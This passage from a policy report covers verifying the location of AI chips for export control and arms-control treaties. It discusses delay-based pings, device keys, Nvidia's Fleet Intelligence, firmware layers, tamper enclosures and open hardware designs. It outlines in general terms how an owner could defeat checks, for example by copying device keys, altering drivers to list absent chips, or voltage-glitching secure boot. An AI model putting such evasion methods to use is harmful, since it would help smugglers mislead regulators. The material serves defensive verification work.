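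An owner can also delay replies on purpose. This does not help a chip pass a simple test of whether it is outside China, because the delay only makes the chip look as though it could be further away. Delays are more useful for faking a particular position. IAPS cites 2010 work in which added delays moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

### What a copied key does to the check

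Suppose an engineer in Shanghai extracts the device key from a smuggled chip and loads it onto an ordinary server in Singapore. The server signs the random number and replies within 2 milliseconds. The reply time correctly places whatever holds the key within 300 km of the landmark, but the chip is running in Shanghai.

Better timing would not expose this. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of its key, and in small-scale tests they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. The method would need testing on far more chips, and against attempts to imitate a fingerprint, before a government could depend on it.

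Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys, unless he found a flaw that exposed the keys to software. That much work may deter a trading company, but a state could afford a laboratory to do it and would have more to gain from keeping the method secret.

### What the check would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a system aimed only at smuggling would need at most several dozen landmark servers, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Forty servers at the top of both ranges would cost $900,000 over three years, which is consistent with IAPS's overall estimate of less than $1 million for several years.

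Transformer reports a much higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 420 H100 chips at $30,000 each, so server costs are unlikely to determine whether a government adopts the method. Investigating chips that fail the check could easily cost more, particularly if many fail despite being where they should be.

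Much of the necessary hardware already exists. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the required key is already in its processors. Transformer also cites an IAPS estimate that deployment could take as little as six months. In a demonstration with H100s, researchers used servers from Google's Cloud Run service as landmarks, which suggests that an operator could rent landmarks instead of building them. The demonstration supports the claim that the parts work together, but it provides little evidence of whether the check would work against an owner determined to defeat it.

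Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had in effect said "yes, of course we can do it" in private technical talks about complying with the Chip Security Act, but never put it in writing. Infobae, which relays his account, adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that pings were also the cheapest option, according to Infobae's summary of the same reporting. This is plausible for many chips, because one landmark can check thousands while the cost of audits rises with every site. For a few chips in one building, a visit might well be cheaper. A signed company statement would presumably be cheaper still, unless one counts the work of making it reliable.

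### Pings, site visits and video

Avellar and Grunewald compare the delay check with two kinds of inspection. They think a government could introduce any of the three within about a year.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | An inspector can see and handle the equipment | High cost in staff and travel | Selected high-risk exports |
| Video inspection directed by an auditor | Cheaper than a visit | The owner can stage the scene or create false video with AI | Following up a suspicion |
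| Delay check | Near-real-time information about many chips | Little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse | Routine first check |

Delay checks and physical inspections fail in different ways, so they work better together. The dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case could not have signed a random number, so a delay check would have revealed a problem if the real chips had been enrolled. A delay check cannot find a chip that nobody enrolled, but an inspector might notice an extra row of machines.

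Avellar and Grunewald suggest using delay checks first, then sending an inspector or asking for video if something looks wrong. An inspector could also pick a few racks at random and have their chips sign a challenge on the spot. This would be particularly useful between rival states, because each side's inspectors could see which machine they were testing.

### Fleet Intelligence, from option to requirement

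Nvidia announced a monitoring service for data centres in December 2025 and later named it Fleet Intelligence. *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management* described software that customers could choose to install, which would read data from chips but could not change their settings. Nvidia advertised it for ordinary maintenance, such as spotting overheated or failing processors. The company also stated that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

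Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia offers it for free, and the company's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* describes how it works. Each server runs a small program, whose code Nvidia has published, that sends data about the processors and their network connections to Nvidia's cloud service. The program also obtains an attestation daily or on demand, and Nvidia's attestation server marks it as a pass or a fail.

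Fleet Intelligence covers three generations of Nvidia chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but offers attestation only on the newer two. It can therefore monitor an H100, which is a Hopper chip, but does not obtain signed proof that the chip is genuine. The H100 can provide such proof, and the demonstration reported by Transformer relied on it. If a mandate counted every monitored chip as verified, it would include H100s for which the service had obtained no such proof.

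Nvidia later required computing providers in Southeast Asia to enrol in the service if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg. Partners receive Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Enrolment otherwise remained voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

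The requirement that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 went further. It applies to some foreign neoclouds, which are cloud providers that specialise in AI computing. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool would verify which chips these providers have and where the chips are, for audits by the US Commerce Department. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* also describes the change as additional location information for US government audits. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery.

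Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about 0.5% of the frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count, which also includes other makers' products. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia gave no timetable for the requirement. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no specific enforcement procedures or penalties. A threat to withhold future chips could still persuade companies that depend on them to comply.

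### How Nvidia finds a chip's location

Nvidia has publicly said that Fleet Intelligence can verify a chip's identity and location, but there is less evidence about how it does so. In December 2025, TRT World quoted an unnamed Nvidia official as saying that the software would approximate a chip's position from communication delays with servers run by Nvidia. Tom's Hardware also describes the method as using network delay. People familiar with the technology said Nvidia had demonstrated the software privately. According to Infobae, Nvidia also confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

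In its own two descriptions, Nvidia says that a customer can view its chips by "compute zones", groups of machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. Neither description mentions delay, so some locations may simply be what the customer entered at enrolment. TecnoAndroid points out that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify location during the audits.

The official's account makes it likely that Nvidia has a working delay method, but it doesn't establish that the 100,000 enrolled chips undergo delay checks or that the audits will use such checks. The Commerce Department could find out by asking Nvidia for the measured round-trip times, the positions of the landmarks and the speed used in the calculation. If Nvidia could supply only a country name, the department would be relying on the company's word and perhaps on the customer's.

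### What a rival state would learn

If China received the full results of a reliable delay check on an American company's chip, it would learn that something holding the chip's device key was within a certain distance of a landmark at a certain time. It would not learn who was using the chip or for what, whether the company had other chips it had not enrolled, or where the chip was between checks.

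Export officers want to know that a chip is outside certain countries, which a few distant landmarks can often show. Negotiators of an agreement would probably want to confirm instead that chips are inside the data centres each side has declared. To place a chip within 15 km, the whole exchange between the landmark and the chip, including the signing, would have to take no more than 0.1 milliseconds. Each side would need landmarks in or beside the other's data centres, and even then the chip might sign too slowly.

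The host state could tamper with landmarks on its territory. IAPS cites research in which control of a third of the landmarks was enough to shift an estimated position by about 700 km. It puts the harder cases of treaty verification in its most demanding category, where attackers have large resources and do not mind being caught, and where the system needs provably secure hardware or software. A state with those resources could not get around the limit set by the speed of light in a vacuum, but it might be able to compromise a device key.

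Stored results would only partly help a rival. China could use the chip's public key to check the signature years later, but the signature covers the random number, not how long the reply took. For that, China would have to rely on the two clock readings recorded by the landmark's operator. To be sure of the distance, it would have to time the reply itself, on a server it controlled.

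## Whether the mechanism sits in silicon, firmware or a driver

A location check relies on several parts of a machine. The silicon holds the device key, the chip's firmware handles the challenge, and a program on the host (the ordinary computer that feeds work to the AI chips) carries the messages to the landmark. The owner fully controls some of these parts and has very little control over others.

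### The layers from the bottom up

The lowest layer consists of circuits that the factory prints into the chip and fuses, which are tiny links that the maker burns once to store a permanent value such as a key. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect mechanisms built into the chip to offer the best security, because an attacker can hardly modify a signal that never leaves it. Baker and colleagues are less confident about the chips that companies actually make. Academics told them that hardware companies rarely hire leading laboratories to attack their products. Baker and colleagues also cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security module in 2020, despite the module's high certification.

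The next layer is the boot code, which is stored in read-only memory and runs first when the chip starts. Before the firmware can run, the boot code checks the maker's signature on it, a procedure called *secure boot*. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which someone disturbs the chip's voltage at the moment of the check so that forged firmware passes. Designers can defend against this by repeating the check, but they cannot add that defence to the boot code of chips already sold.

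Firmware could observe far more. Petrie and Aarne report that one processor on Nvidia's GPUs, the GPU System Processor, can access everything in the chip, including its memory. That processor does many other jobs, which makes it harder to secure. The security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed often preferred a hardware security module, a region of the chip used only for security, which Nvidia's AI chips lack.

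The *driver* sits above the firmware and is the software the host's operating system uses to control the chip. The *agent*, a separate program on the host, collects readings through the driver and sends them to whoever is monitoring the machine.

| Layer | Who can alter it | What it can observe | Evidence against a hostile owner | Can it reach chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed circuits and fuses | Nobody after manufacture | Only the signals wired to them | Strongest, if the design is sound | No |
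| Boot code in read-only memory | Nobody after manufacture | The firmware as it loads | Strong, but open to voltage attacks | No |
| Updatable firmware | The maker, by a signed update | Potentially most of the chip's activity | Moderate; depends on the two layers below | Yes, if the owner installs the update |
| Driver | The owner | Commands and readings that pass between host and chip | Weak | Yes |
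| Agent on the host | The owner | Whatever the driver and operating system report | Weak | Yes |

### A false report, layer by layer

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur has a licence for 64 AI chips and has secretly sold eight of them to a buyer in Shenzhen. It wants its weekly report to show that it still has all 64.

The easiest method is to edit the agent so that it adds the eight missing serial numbers. The verifier could require an unmodified agent, but the program that checked this would also run on the company's computer. Even an unmodified agent only repeats what it gets from the driver, so the company can instead alter the driver to list eight absent chips with believable temperatures.

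This stops working once the verifier sends each of the 64 chips a fresh random number to sign. The driver can relay the numbers and signatures, but it cannot produce a signature without a device key. The company might still forward eight of the numbers to Shenzhen and return genuine signatures, so the verifier also has to time the replies.

To beat the timing check as well, the company needs copies of the eight keys. Before selling the chips, it could try to load its own firmware to read them out. Secure boot should reject that firmware. Even if the company gets past secure boot with a voltage attack, it can't copy the keys if a fixed circuit does the signing and never lets firmware read them. But if firmware can read the keys, a server in Kuala Lumpur can soon answer for all eight chips.

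A signature also protects only the data it covers. NVIDIA describes signatures on the measurements that Fleet Intelligence uses to check a chip's firmware and configuration, but mentions none on the power and temperature readings the agent collects. An altered driver could presumably falsify those readings without causing the integrity check to fail. The same would apply to a usage counter unless the chip signed its value.

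One partial remedy is to run the agent inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected mode of the host's processor that can attest to the software it runs. Petrie and Aarne think this makes records harder to falsify, but it does not stop an owner from doing other work outside the protected mode. These environments also have security flaws. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions and related roots of trust.

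Another remedy is to bypass the host. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip company Rambus describes a security processor that runs its own networking software and measures its distance from trusted servers as it starts up. The servers have to prove their identity because, Best points out, the owner of a private data centre could otherwise impersonate them, and the chip would wrongly record that it was 5 milliseconds from a Google server. An update cannot add such a processor to a chip that was built without one.

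### What each Nvidia generation supports

Nvidia's own description of Fleet Intelligence separates monitoring, which relies on the agent, from attestation, which relies on the chip's root of trust.

| Generation | Monitoring in Fleet Intelligence | Attestation in Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere (such as the A100) | Not listed | Not listed |
| Hopper (such as the H100) | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | Yes | Yes |
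| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |

Hopper is marked "No" because of a limit in the service; the H100 itself can attest. Scher and Thiergart, citing Nvidia's documents, report that the chip also supports *confidential computing*, which shields a program and its data from the machine's operator and can attest to what is running. They add that the H100 appears to have rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling old firmware with known faults. They doubt that any of these features would withstand an attack by a state.

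Nvidia's confidential computing was also limited at first. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne found that the early release worked within a single server using Intel or AMD processors, but not across several servers or with Nvidia's own Grace processors. Nvidia did not claim that the feature would resist sophisticated physical tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) reports that Nvidia had suggested the next generation would support work spread over several GPUs.

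Because Hopper's limit lies in the service, a regulator could reasonably ask Nvidia to extend attestation to Hopper chips. If Nvidia declined, the mandate would rely on unsigned reports for a generation of chips still in use.

### How long new silicon takes

Nvidia does not publish its design schedules. Petrie and Aarne cite unnamed sources who say a major architectural change takes three years from design to rollout. An All About Circuits article gives more than three years from design to production for custom silicon, but it presents a start-up's case for using reprogrammable chips instead. The CSIS estimate of two to three years covers only the period up to validation, so it is consistent with both.

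Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding a feature to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. Using Epoch AI's data, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older generation to stop being useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to five years, but they assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

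If the Commerce Department issued a rule in December 2027 requiring a new protected circuit, and chipmakers began work the next month and needed three years, the first chips with the circuit would ship in January 2031. December 2027 is early for such a rule, since under the June 2026 draft a requirement for new hardware might not come until December 2030.

Assume that every chip sold from then on has the circuit, that the number of installed chips grows by a fraction g each year, and that no old chip leaves service. The share still without the circuit after n years is:

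1 / (1 + g)ⁿ

| Yearly growth in installed chips | Without the circuit, January 2033 | Without the circuit, January 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64% | 41% |
| 50% | 44% | 20% |
| 100% | 25% | 6% |

The growth rates are illustrative. Epoch counted 20.2 million frontier chips in 2026. If that were the stock in January 2027 and it grew 50% a year, it would reach about 102 million chips by January 2031, none of which would have the circuit.

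Makers might also phase in the circuit. If only half of the new chips carried it for the first two years, the 50% row would rise to 72% and 32%. The older chips would matter less if measured by computing power. If every new chip had the circuit and did twice the work of an old one, the same row would fall to 29% and 11%.

Chips without the circuit could stay in use after their commercial retirement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) uses a lifetime of about three years for an AI chip. If every chip left service at that age and shipments grew by 50% a year, 21% of installed chips would lack the circuit in January 2033 and none would a year later. But GPUs seldom break down, so most retired chips probably still work. A state that wanted an undeclared data centre might buy them even if an American cloud company did not find them worth the electricity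 to run.

### Adding a device beside the chip

Governments could cover some of these older chips by fitting new hardware next to them. Scher and Thiergart propose a small security processor that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. In 2024 they estimated that development would take "perhaps one to two years", with about another year for mass production and retrofitting. This is quicker than redesigning an AI chip because the added processor can be much slower and simpler. If work began in January 2028, the retrofit would finish between January 2030 and January 2031. The first redesigned chips would go on sale around the later date.

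The estimate of one year to produce and fit the devices now looks optimistic, because Scher and Thiergart made it when they thought the world had a few million high-performance AI chips, far fewer than Epoch has since counted. Fitting one device to each server would reduce the number needed. Inspectors would still have to locate the chips and get the owners to let them in, and Scher and Thiergart expect fitting devices later to be less reliable than adding a feature at the factory.

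Petrie and Aarne consider several places to attach such a device. A spare expansion slot is convenient, but a sophisticated owner might be able to feed false data to a card there. The network card is a better place, because data travelling between servers must pass through it. Replacing it also seems practical, since Amazon already fits its own network cards to some Nvidia systems.

The enclosure matters as much as the added processor because it has to keep that processor and the AI chip together. The processor has its own key, so a quick reply to a landmark server shows only where the processor is. If the owner can detach the AI chip and ship it to Shenzhen, the processor will still give correct answers from Kuala Lumpur.

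One kind of enclosure erases the key when opened, but it needs a power source, even during shipping. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes an alternative that needs no battery, because the key is derived from the enclosure's physical structure and cutting into the enclosure destroys it. Designers would also have to adapt enclosures made for small security devices to chips that run much hotter.

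States that allowed inspections could accept a simpler enclosure that only reveals tampering. Petrie and Aarne think a team could adapt existing seals, locks and cameras with two to ten person-years of work and have a design ready for use in one to three years. They acknowledge that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated. Doing this to a large fraction of a data centre's machines, under cameras, would be much harder than doing it once in a laboratory.

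### Software now or silicon at once

Software is quick and cheap to introduce. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing firmware for a location check would cost under $1 million. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that location verification was "a low-lift intervention" compared with proposals that need more research. This is a persuasive case for using software against smuggling, because smugglers are moving chips now and a circuit that arrives in 2031 will be too late to stop them. Early use would also expose design faults before anybody made them permanent, an advantage that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* claims for starting with existing features.

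But firmware can only build on what the silicon contains. The first step in Avellar and Grunewald's plan includes giving each chip a unique secret key and storing it securely. A firmware update can use a key installed at the factory. If a chip has no key, someone has to insert one while the owner has the chip, and a rival would have good reason to distrust that key.

The argument for silicon is mainly about time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that strong physical security and the methods to verify it could take several years to develop, so work may have to start well before any government needs them. Ansari adds that hardware rules are practical only while a few companies dominate chipmaking, and that this period may last about as long as the research takes.

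The circuits can be small. Ansari cites a design in which 10,000 licence-checking blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Factory procedures can be surprisingly expensive. Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering that, in a 2020 analysis, embedding location tracking in secure rooms would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, and the company decided against it. An extra $3 would be negligible on a $30,000 AI chip, although the procedure for such a chip would probably cost more. Delay and lost performance may worry chipmakers more than chip area or factory costs. One expert told Baker and colleagues that it is very difficult to convince hardware companies to give up performance for security.

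A more serious objection is that nobody yet knows what an agreement would measure. A circuit designed for the wrong task would waste years, and Chinese officials who suspected a backdoor in the H20 would be unlikely to welcome an American chip with unexplained spare circuits. Both problems are reasons to reserve only a few general features and to publish their purpose, perhaps using an open-source root of trust.

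Four hardware features would probably be enough: a key that firmware can use but not read, a circuit that signs quickly, a protected counter for firmware versions, and some unused fuses for additional keys. These features would leave open what the chip later reports, and engineers could include them in the next design while Nvidia improves the software for its present chips. The June draft does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes, but chipmakers can make them voluntarily. In the example with 50% growth, delaying the first chips with these features from January 2031 to January 2032 would put another 51 million chips into service without them.

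## Secret or open designs

A protected device key and a fast signing circuit are of little use to a rival state unless it can check that the chip contains them and nothing that undermines them. A government trying to catch smugglers, however, has an interest in secrecy, because smugglers who know how it detects them can change their methods.

For example, Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 of Nvidia's export-controlled B300 chips in China Telecom's network. Lava found them through Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, a monitoring program that outsiders can often reach over the internet, sometimes without a password. An operator who reads the article can block that access in an afternoon. The method may help an export agency once or twice, but two states could hardly base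 an agreement on a method that works only if the other side is careless.

### What a rival has to see

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an army's cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the equipment. *Kerckhoffs's principle* now means that a system should stay secure when an opponent knows everything about it except the keys. The reason is that an army can replace a key overnight but cannot recall a leaked design.

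A design that meets the principle loses little security when outsiders read it. This removes the main reason for secrecy, though the principle does not require anyone to publish. A delay check comes close to meeting it. A smuggler who knows the position of every landmark server and the whole signing procedure still cannot sign without the device key or send a signal faster than light.

The mechanism can therefore be divided into parts that a rival must see and parts that can stay secret.

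| Part | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol (the messages and their order) | Publish | Both sides must agree on what a valid reply proves |
| Firmware source code | Publish | It determines what the chip measures and sends |
| Circuit design of the security functions | Publish | An extra circuit could leak the key or disable the chip |
| Results of tests and attempted attacks | Publish, once engineers have repaired what they can | They show how much effort a forgery takes |
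| Device keys | Keep secret | Anyone who has one can impersonate the chip |
| Time and place of spot checks | Keep secret until the check | A cheat with advance notice can move the evidence |
| Detection thresholds | Keep secret until the results are in | A cheat who knows the limit can stay just below it |

Keeping a threshold secret can make evasion harder, but it can also create distrust between rivals. Suppose an American verifier plans to question any Chinese data centre whose chips miss more than 3% of their challenges. China can hold its unreported removals to 2.9% if it knows the figure, but if it doesn't, it may suspect that the Americans picked the figure after seeing the results.

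A standard cryptographic method avoids both problems. Before measuring, the verifier joins the threshold to a long random number and publishes a digital fingerprint of the result. Afterwards it reveals the threshold and the random number, and China checks that they produce the same fingerprint. Without the random number, China could discover the threshold early by fingerprinting every plausible percentage until one matched.

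The two states could choose inspection sites in a similar way. Each would pick a random number and publish its fingerprint. Both would then reveal their numbers, and the sum would select the site. Neither could steer the choice as long as at least one of them picked honestly.

### What stays valuable only while it is secret

Some protections become less effective when their owner describes them. A chip or its enclosure may contain sensors that erase the key when they detect light, drilling or an odd voltage. Someone who knows where a sensor is and what triggers it can plan a way around it, rather than guess and risk ruining an expensive chip with each mistake.

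Designers can reduce this loss by putting the secret in each device instead of in the design. Some enclosures already do this by deriving a key from their own physical structure, since a published drawing does not show the irregularities of any one enclosure. Makers could also vary a sensor's trigger point from chip to chip. An attacker would still have some advantage from at least knowing what kind of sensor to expect.

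Flaws that nobody can repair are a bigger worry. Baker and colleagues warn that openness could help a cheat fool a verification mechanism, especially if its designers lack the time to make it fully secure. Chipmakers would do better to publish a design while they can still change it than after it has been built into a million chips.

Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be best to let the public vet some details and keep others confidential, so that both known and unknown methods deter violations. Between rivals, this can work if the secret methods stay out of the other side's chips. Chinese engineers who found an undocumented sensor in an American chip would have no reason to believe it was only there to catch smugglers. Using an informant at a server distributor or searching for exposed monitoring programs adds nothing to the chip, so an export agency could keep those methods secret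 without making the published mechanism less useful for mutual verification later.

### How China read a closed chip

China questioned Nvidia about the H20 soon after American proposals to track chips. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports that on 21 July 2025 the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign makers might build backdoors into chips, and suggested using domestic chips for sensitive posts. Days later the White House published an AI Action Plan that proposed exploring location features on advanced chips. The Cyberspace Administration announced its summons on 31 July and referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions, according to Tang's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (2025). The Chip Security Act had not advanced since it was introduced in May, so a proposal was enough to prompt the summons.

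China's cyberspace regulator asked Nvidia for explanations and "relevant proof materials" (China Daily, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025). A day after Nvidia's denial, a commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing proof of security" (Jiang, 2025). In August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, claimed that a hardware backdoor could shut down the H20 chips (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media*).

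*No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA's longer statement of its position, argues that a hardwired kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and that sound security comes from internal testing, independent validation and compliance with standards. The case against kill switches is reasonable, but a maker's assertion cannot prove that a chip has no hidden function, and the statement gave Chinese engineers nothing to examine.

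When parts of a chip are secret, people also have to guess what they do. Today Headline's *China fears Nvidia chips could track, trace and shut down its AIs* quotes the columnist Wang Xinxi, who reasoned that a backdoor was technically possible because Nvidia's chips hold encrypted data in private areas. By that reasoning, any chip that protects a key is suspect. If Nvidia published the circuits and firmware around the private area, critics could see what that area can do without reading the key inside.

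Openness might not have satisfied Chinese officials, who also had commercial reasons to discourage the H20. Geopolitechs notes that scepticism rose after members of the US cabinet called the chip outdated and said its sale could curb Huawei's growth. In 2023, China had also failed the American memory maker Micron in a security review less than two months after opening it, and some Chinese companies then removed Micron's products. A government that wants its companies to buy domestic chips can always find another objection, so the H20 case is better evidence of what a rival will ask for than of what would satisfy it.

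### Which parts of Nvidia's tool are open

In its denial, Nvidia distinguished hardwired controls from optional software that the user controls. Fleet Intelligence began as optional software, but Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud providers to use it. Reassurance therefore depends less on the customer's consent and more on the published code.

NVIDIA released the agent's source code so that customers could audit it, and built the agent on other open-source tools.

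| Part of the tool | What an outsider can examine |
|---|---|
| Agent that collects and sends data | Source code |
| GPUd and DCGM, which read the chip's condition | Source code |
| Attestation SDK, which requests signed evidence from the chip | Source code |
| Nvidia's attestation server, which compares the evidence with expected values | The pass or fail result |
| Expected values, which Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware | The values at most, without the source code behind them |
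| Firmware on the GPU | Compiled code that Nvidia has signed |
| Root of trust and other circuits | Nvidia's general descriptions |
| Delay-based location method | Brief remarks by an unnamed official |

Anyone can read the agent's code to see what data it sends to Nvidia, which should reassure a data-centre owner worried about spying. But the owner can alter the agent, so a rival state has to rely on the chip's firmware and root of trust, which produce the signatures that the agent requests. Nvidia has not made the code and circuits for these parts public.

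Publishing the location method would be the easiest improvement. If the method works as the official described, Nvidia would lose little by disclosing where its servers are, what speed it assumes and how often it measures. If smugglers could defeat the check by learning these details, it would be too weak for a rival to rely on.

### What OpenTitan and Caliptra add

Two projects already publish designs for the root of trust, the part that matters most. Google and partners launched one of them, the open-source OpenTitan, in 2019, and lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, manages it. Anyone can download OpenTitan's firmware, documentation, tests and circuit description, which is the code that design software uses to work out where each transistor and wire should go.

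OpenTitan began as a separate security chip, and Google chose it for Chromebook laptops. The design of its tamper sensors is only partly open. The project publishes a model of how the analogue block containing the voltage and clock sensors behaves, but the real circuits depend on a factory's proprietary process.

Caliptra is closer to what an AI chip needs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced it in 2022 as a small block for larger data-centre processors, including GPUs. The project publishes the block's circuit description, read-only boot code and firmware. Caliptra holds a device identity, measures the firmware the chip loads and signs the result, which covers most of what an attestation requires.

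Nvidia helped found Caliptra but is not thereby committed to using it in every product. Nvidia attributes the attestation in Fleet Intelligence to its own root of trust and does not mention Caliptra, so a rival could not assume that a Blackwell chip contains Caliptra's open design. A buyer or regulator could ask each maker which of its accelerators include Caliptra, which version they use and what the maker changed.

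Baker and colleagues note in a footnote that an open root of trust, such as Caliptra, might be a decoy. A maker could include a perfect copy of Caliptra but connect the important functions to another circuit. The Caliptra block would then sign accurate statements about its own firmware while a second processor ran code that those statements did not cover. The inspector therefore also needs the design of the block's connections to the rest of the chip, which the Caliptra project cannot publish because each chipmaker designs its own.

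### Matching the chip to the plans

A published design shows what a maker says it built. Laboratories can compare a finished chip with the design using methods the industry already applies to failed chips and patent disputes. Baker and colleagues describe the steps roughly as follows.

1. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and strip each one down layer by layer, which destroys it.
2. They photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout that the maker disclosed.
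3. Software works out from the layout which components connect to which, and the inspectors compare this circuit with the published description.
4. Analysts search the description itself for backdoors, because a chip can match its plans perfectly while the plans contain one.

The third step, matching a scanned layout to its source description, has no complete solution yet, and Baker and colleagues list it as an open research problem. Inspectors could instead rerun the maker's design software and check whether it produces the same layout, but a run for a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and two runs may give different results.

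The number of chips to destroy depends on how many the maker might have altered. If a fraction f of the chips are altered and inspectors pick n at random, the chance of picking at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of chips altered | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Value destroyed at $30,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | $150,000 |
| 10% | 29 | $870,000 |
| 1% | 299 | $9.0 million |
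| 0.1% | 2,995 | $89.9 million |

These costs exclude the laboratory and assume that inspectors can recognise an alteration. A backdoor in the plans would appear in every chip, because the factory prints them all from the same masks, so inspectors would need only a handful of samples to find it. Substituted chips are harder to catch because a small sample could miss them. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months, so altering 1% of a million chips, or 10,000, would be enough.

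Inspection is also slow because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues propose stripping many copies at once, each down to a different layer, or scanning only the security block. Spreading the layers over 100 copies works well against a backdoor that every chip shares, but badly if only 1% of chips are altered, because the one altered copy may be stripped to the wrong layer. Scanning only the security block would miss a second processor elsewhere on the chip, so inspectors would need to scan the block's connections too.

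Joint oversight of manufacturing would reduce the reliance on samples. Inspectors from both sides could compare the layout file that reaches the factory with the agreed one, then follow the masks and wafers through production. But TSMC's advanced factories are mostly in Taiwan, and asking Taiwan to admit Chinese state inspectors would be an extraordinary political request. Both sides might accept inspectors from a third country. Oversight also wouldn't help verify chips that have already left the factory.

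### Six reasons to doubt the hardware

Chip inspection addresses one of six obstacles that Baker and colleagues see to confidence in an AI chip's security features.

| Obstacle | Remedies they discuss | What publishing the design would add |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Attack tests by world-class teams; other layers of verification | More researchers could look for faults |
| Weak security practices | A dedicated security block; outside testing | Outsiders could see whether the maker had followed good practice |
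| Performance competes with security | Separate devices for verification | Little |
| Untrusted supply chain | Design disclosure, sample scanning, oversight of manufacture | A standard to compare the chip with |
| Untrusted surroundings | Cameras and other physical monitoring | Little, and it may help an attacker |
| Flaws that nobody can fix after manufacture | Cancelled keys; reliance on other methods | Earlier discovery, if publication precedes production |

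Baker and colleagues cite the iPhone as an exception to the generally poor security record. Hobbyists often broke its protections in the early 2010s, but they can now do so publicly only on phones with outdated software. This improvement depended on Apple having a strong commercial reason to keep working on security. AI chips have had less outside scrutiny. Nvidia stated that it had no programme to reward people who report flaws. Even companies with such programmes rarely pay more than $100,000 for a serious hardware flaw, and an intelligence service would probably pay more to keep one secret.

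Publishing a design will not fix this unless someone searches it for flaws. A government that wanted a credible design could pay several independent laboratories to attack it and publish their findings. Baker and colleagues suggest an international contest run by NIST, the American standards agency, or tests by intelligence agencies. A public contest would be more useful to a rival government, which might suspect an intelligence agency of keeping some flaws secret for its own use.

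The supply-chain obstacle is unusually hard to overcome between rivals because the designer may be hostile. Much research on hardware security assumes an honest designer and a dishonest factory. If China cannot trust Nvidia, it also cannot trust Nvidia's list of approved firmware fingerprints. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides produce the fingerprints together by emulating a proper start-up on protected hardware. If the firmware were published, each side could also build the code itself and check that the fingerprints match.

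### Publication or appointed experts

Chipmakers would resist publishing a full GPU design because it is their main asset, and export rules may limit what they can show to foreigners. Baker and colleagues reply that better-vetted products would partly compensate chipmakers, and that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs. The thefts give a company little reason to publish, because a stolen design held by one competitor does less damage than a design anyone can download.

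The alternative is to let a few appointed experts inspect the design in confidence. Two precedents suggest what can go wrong.

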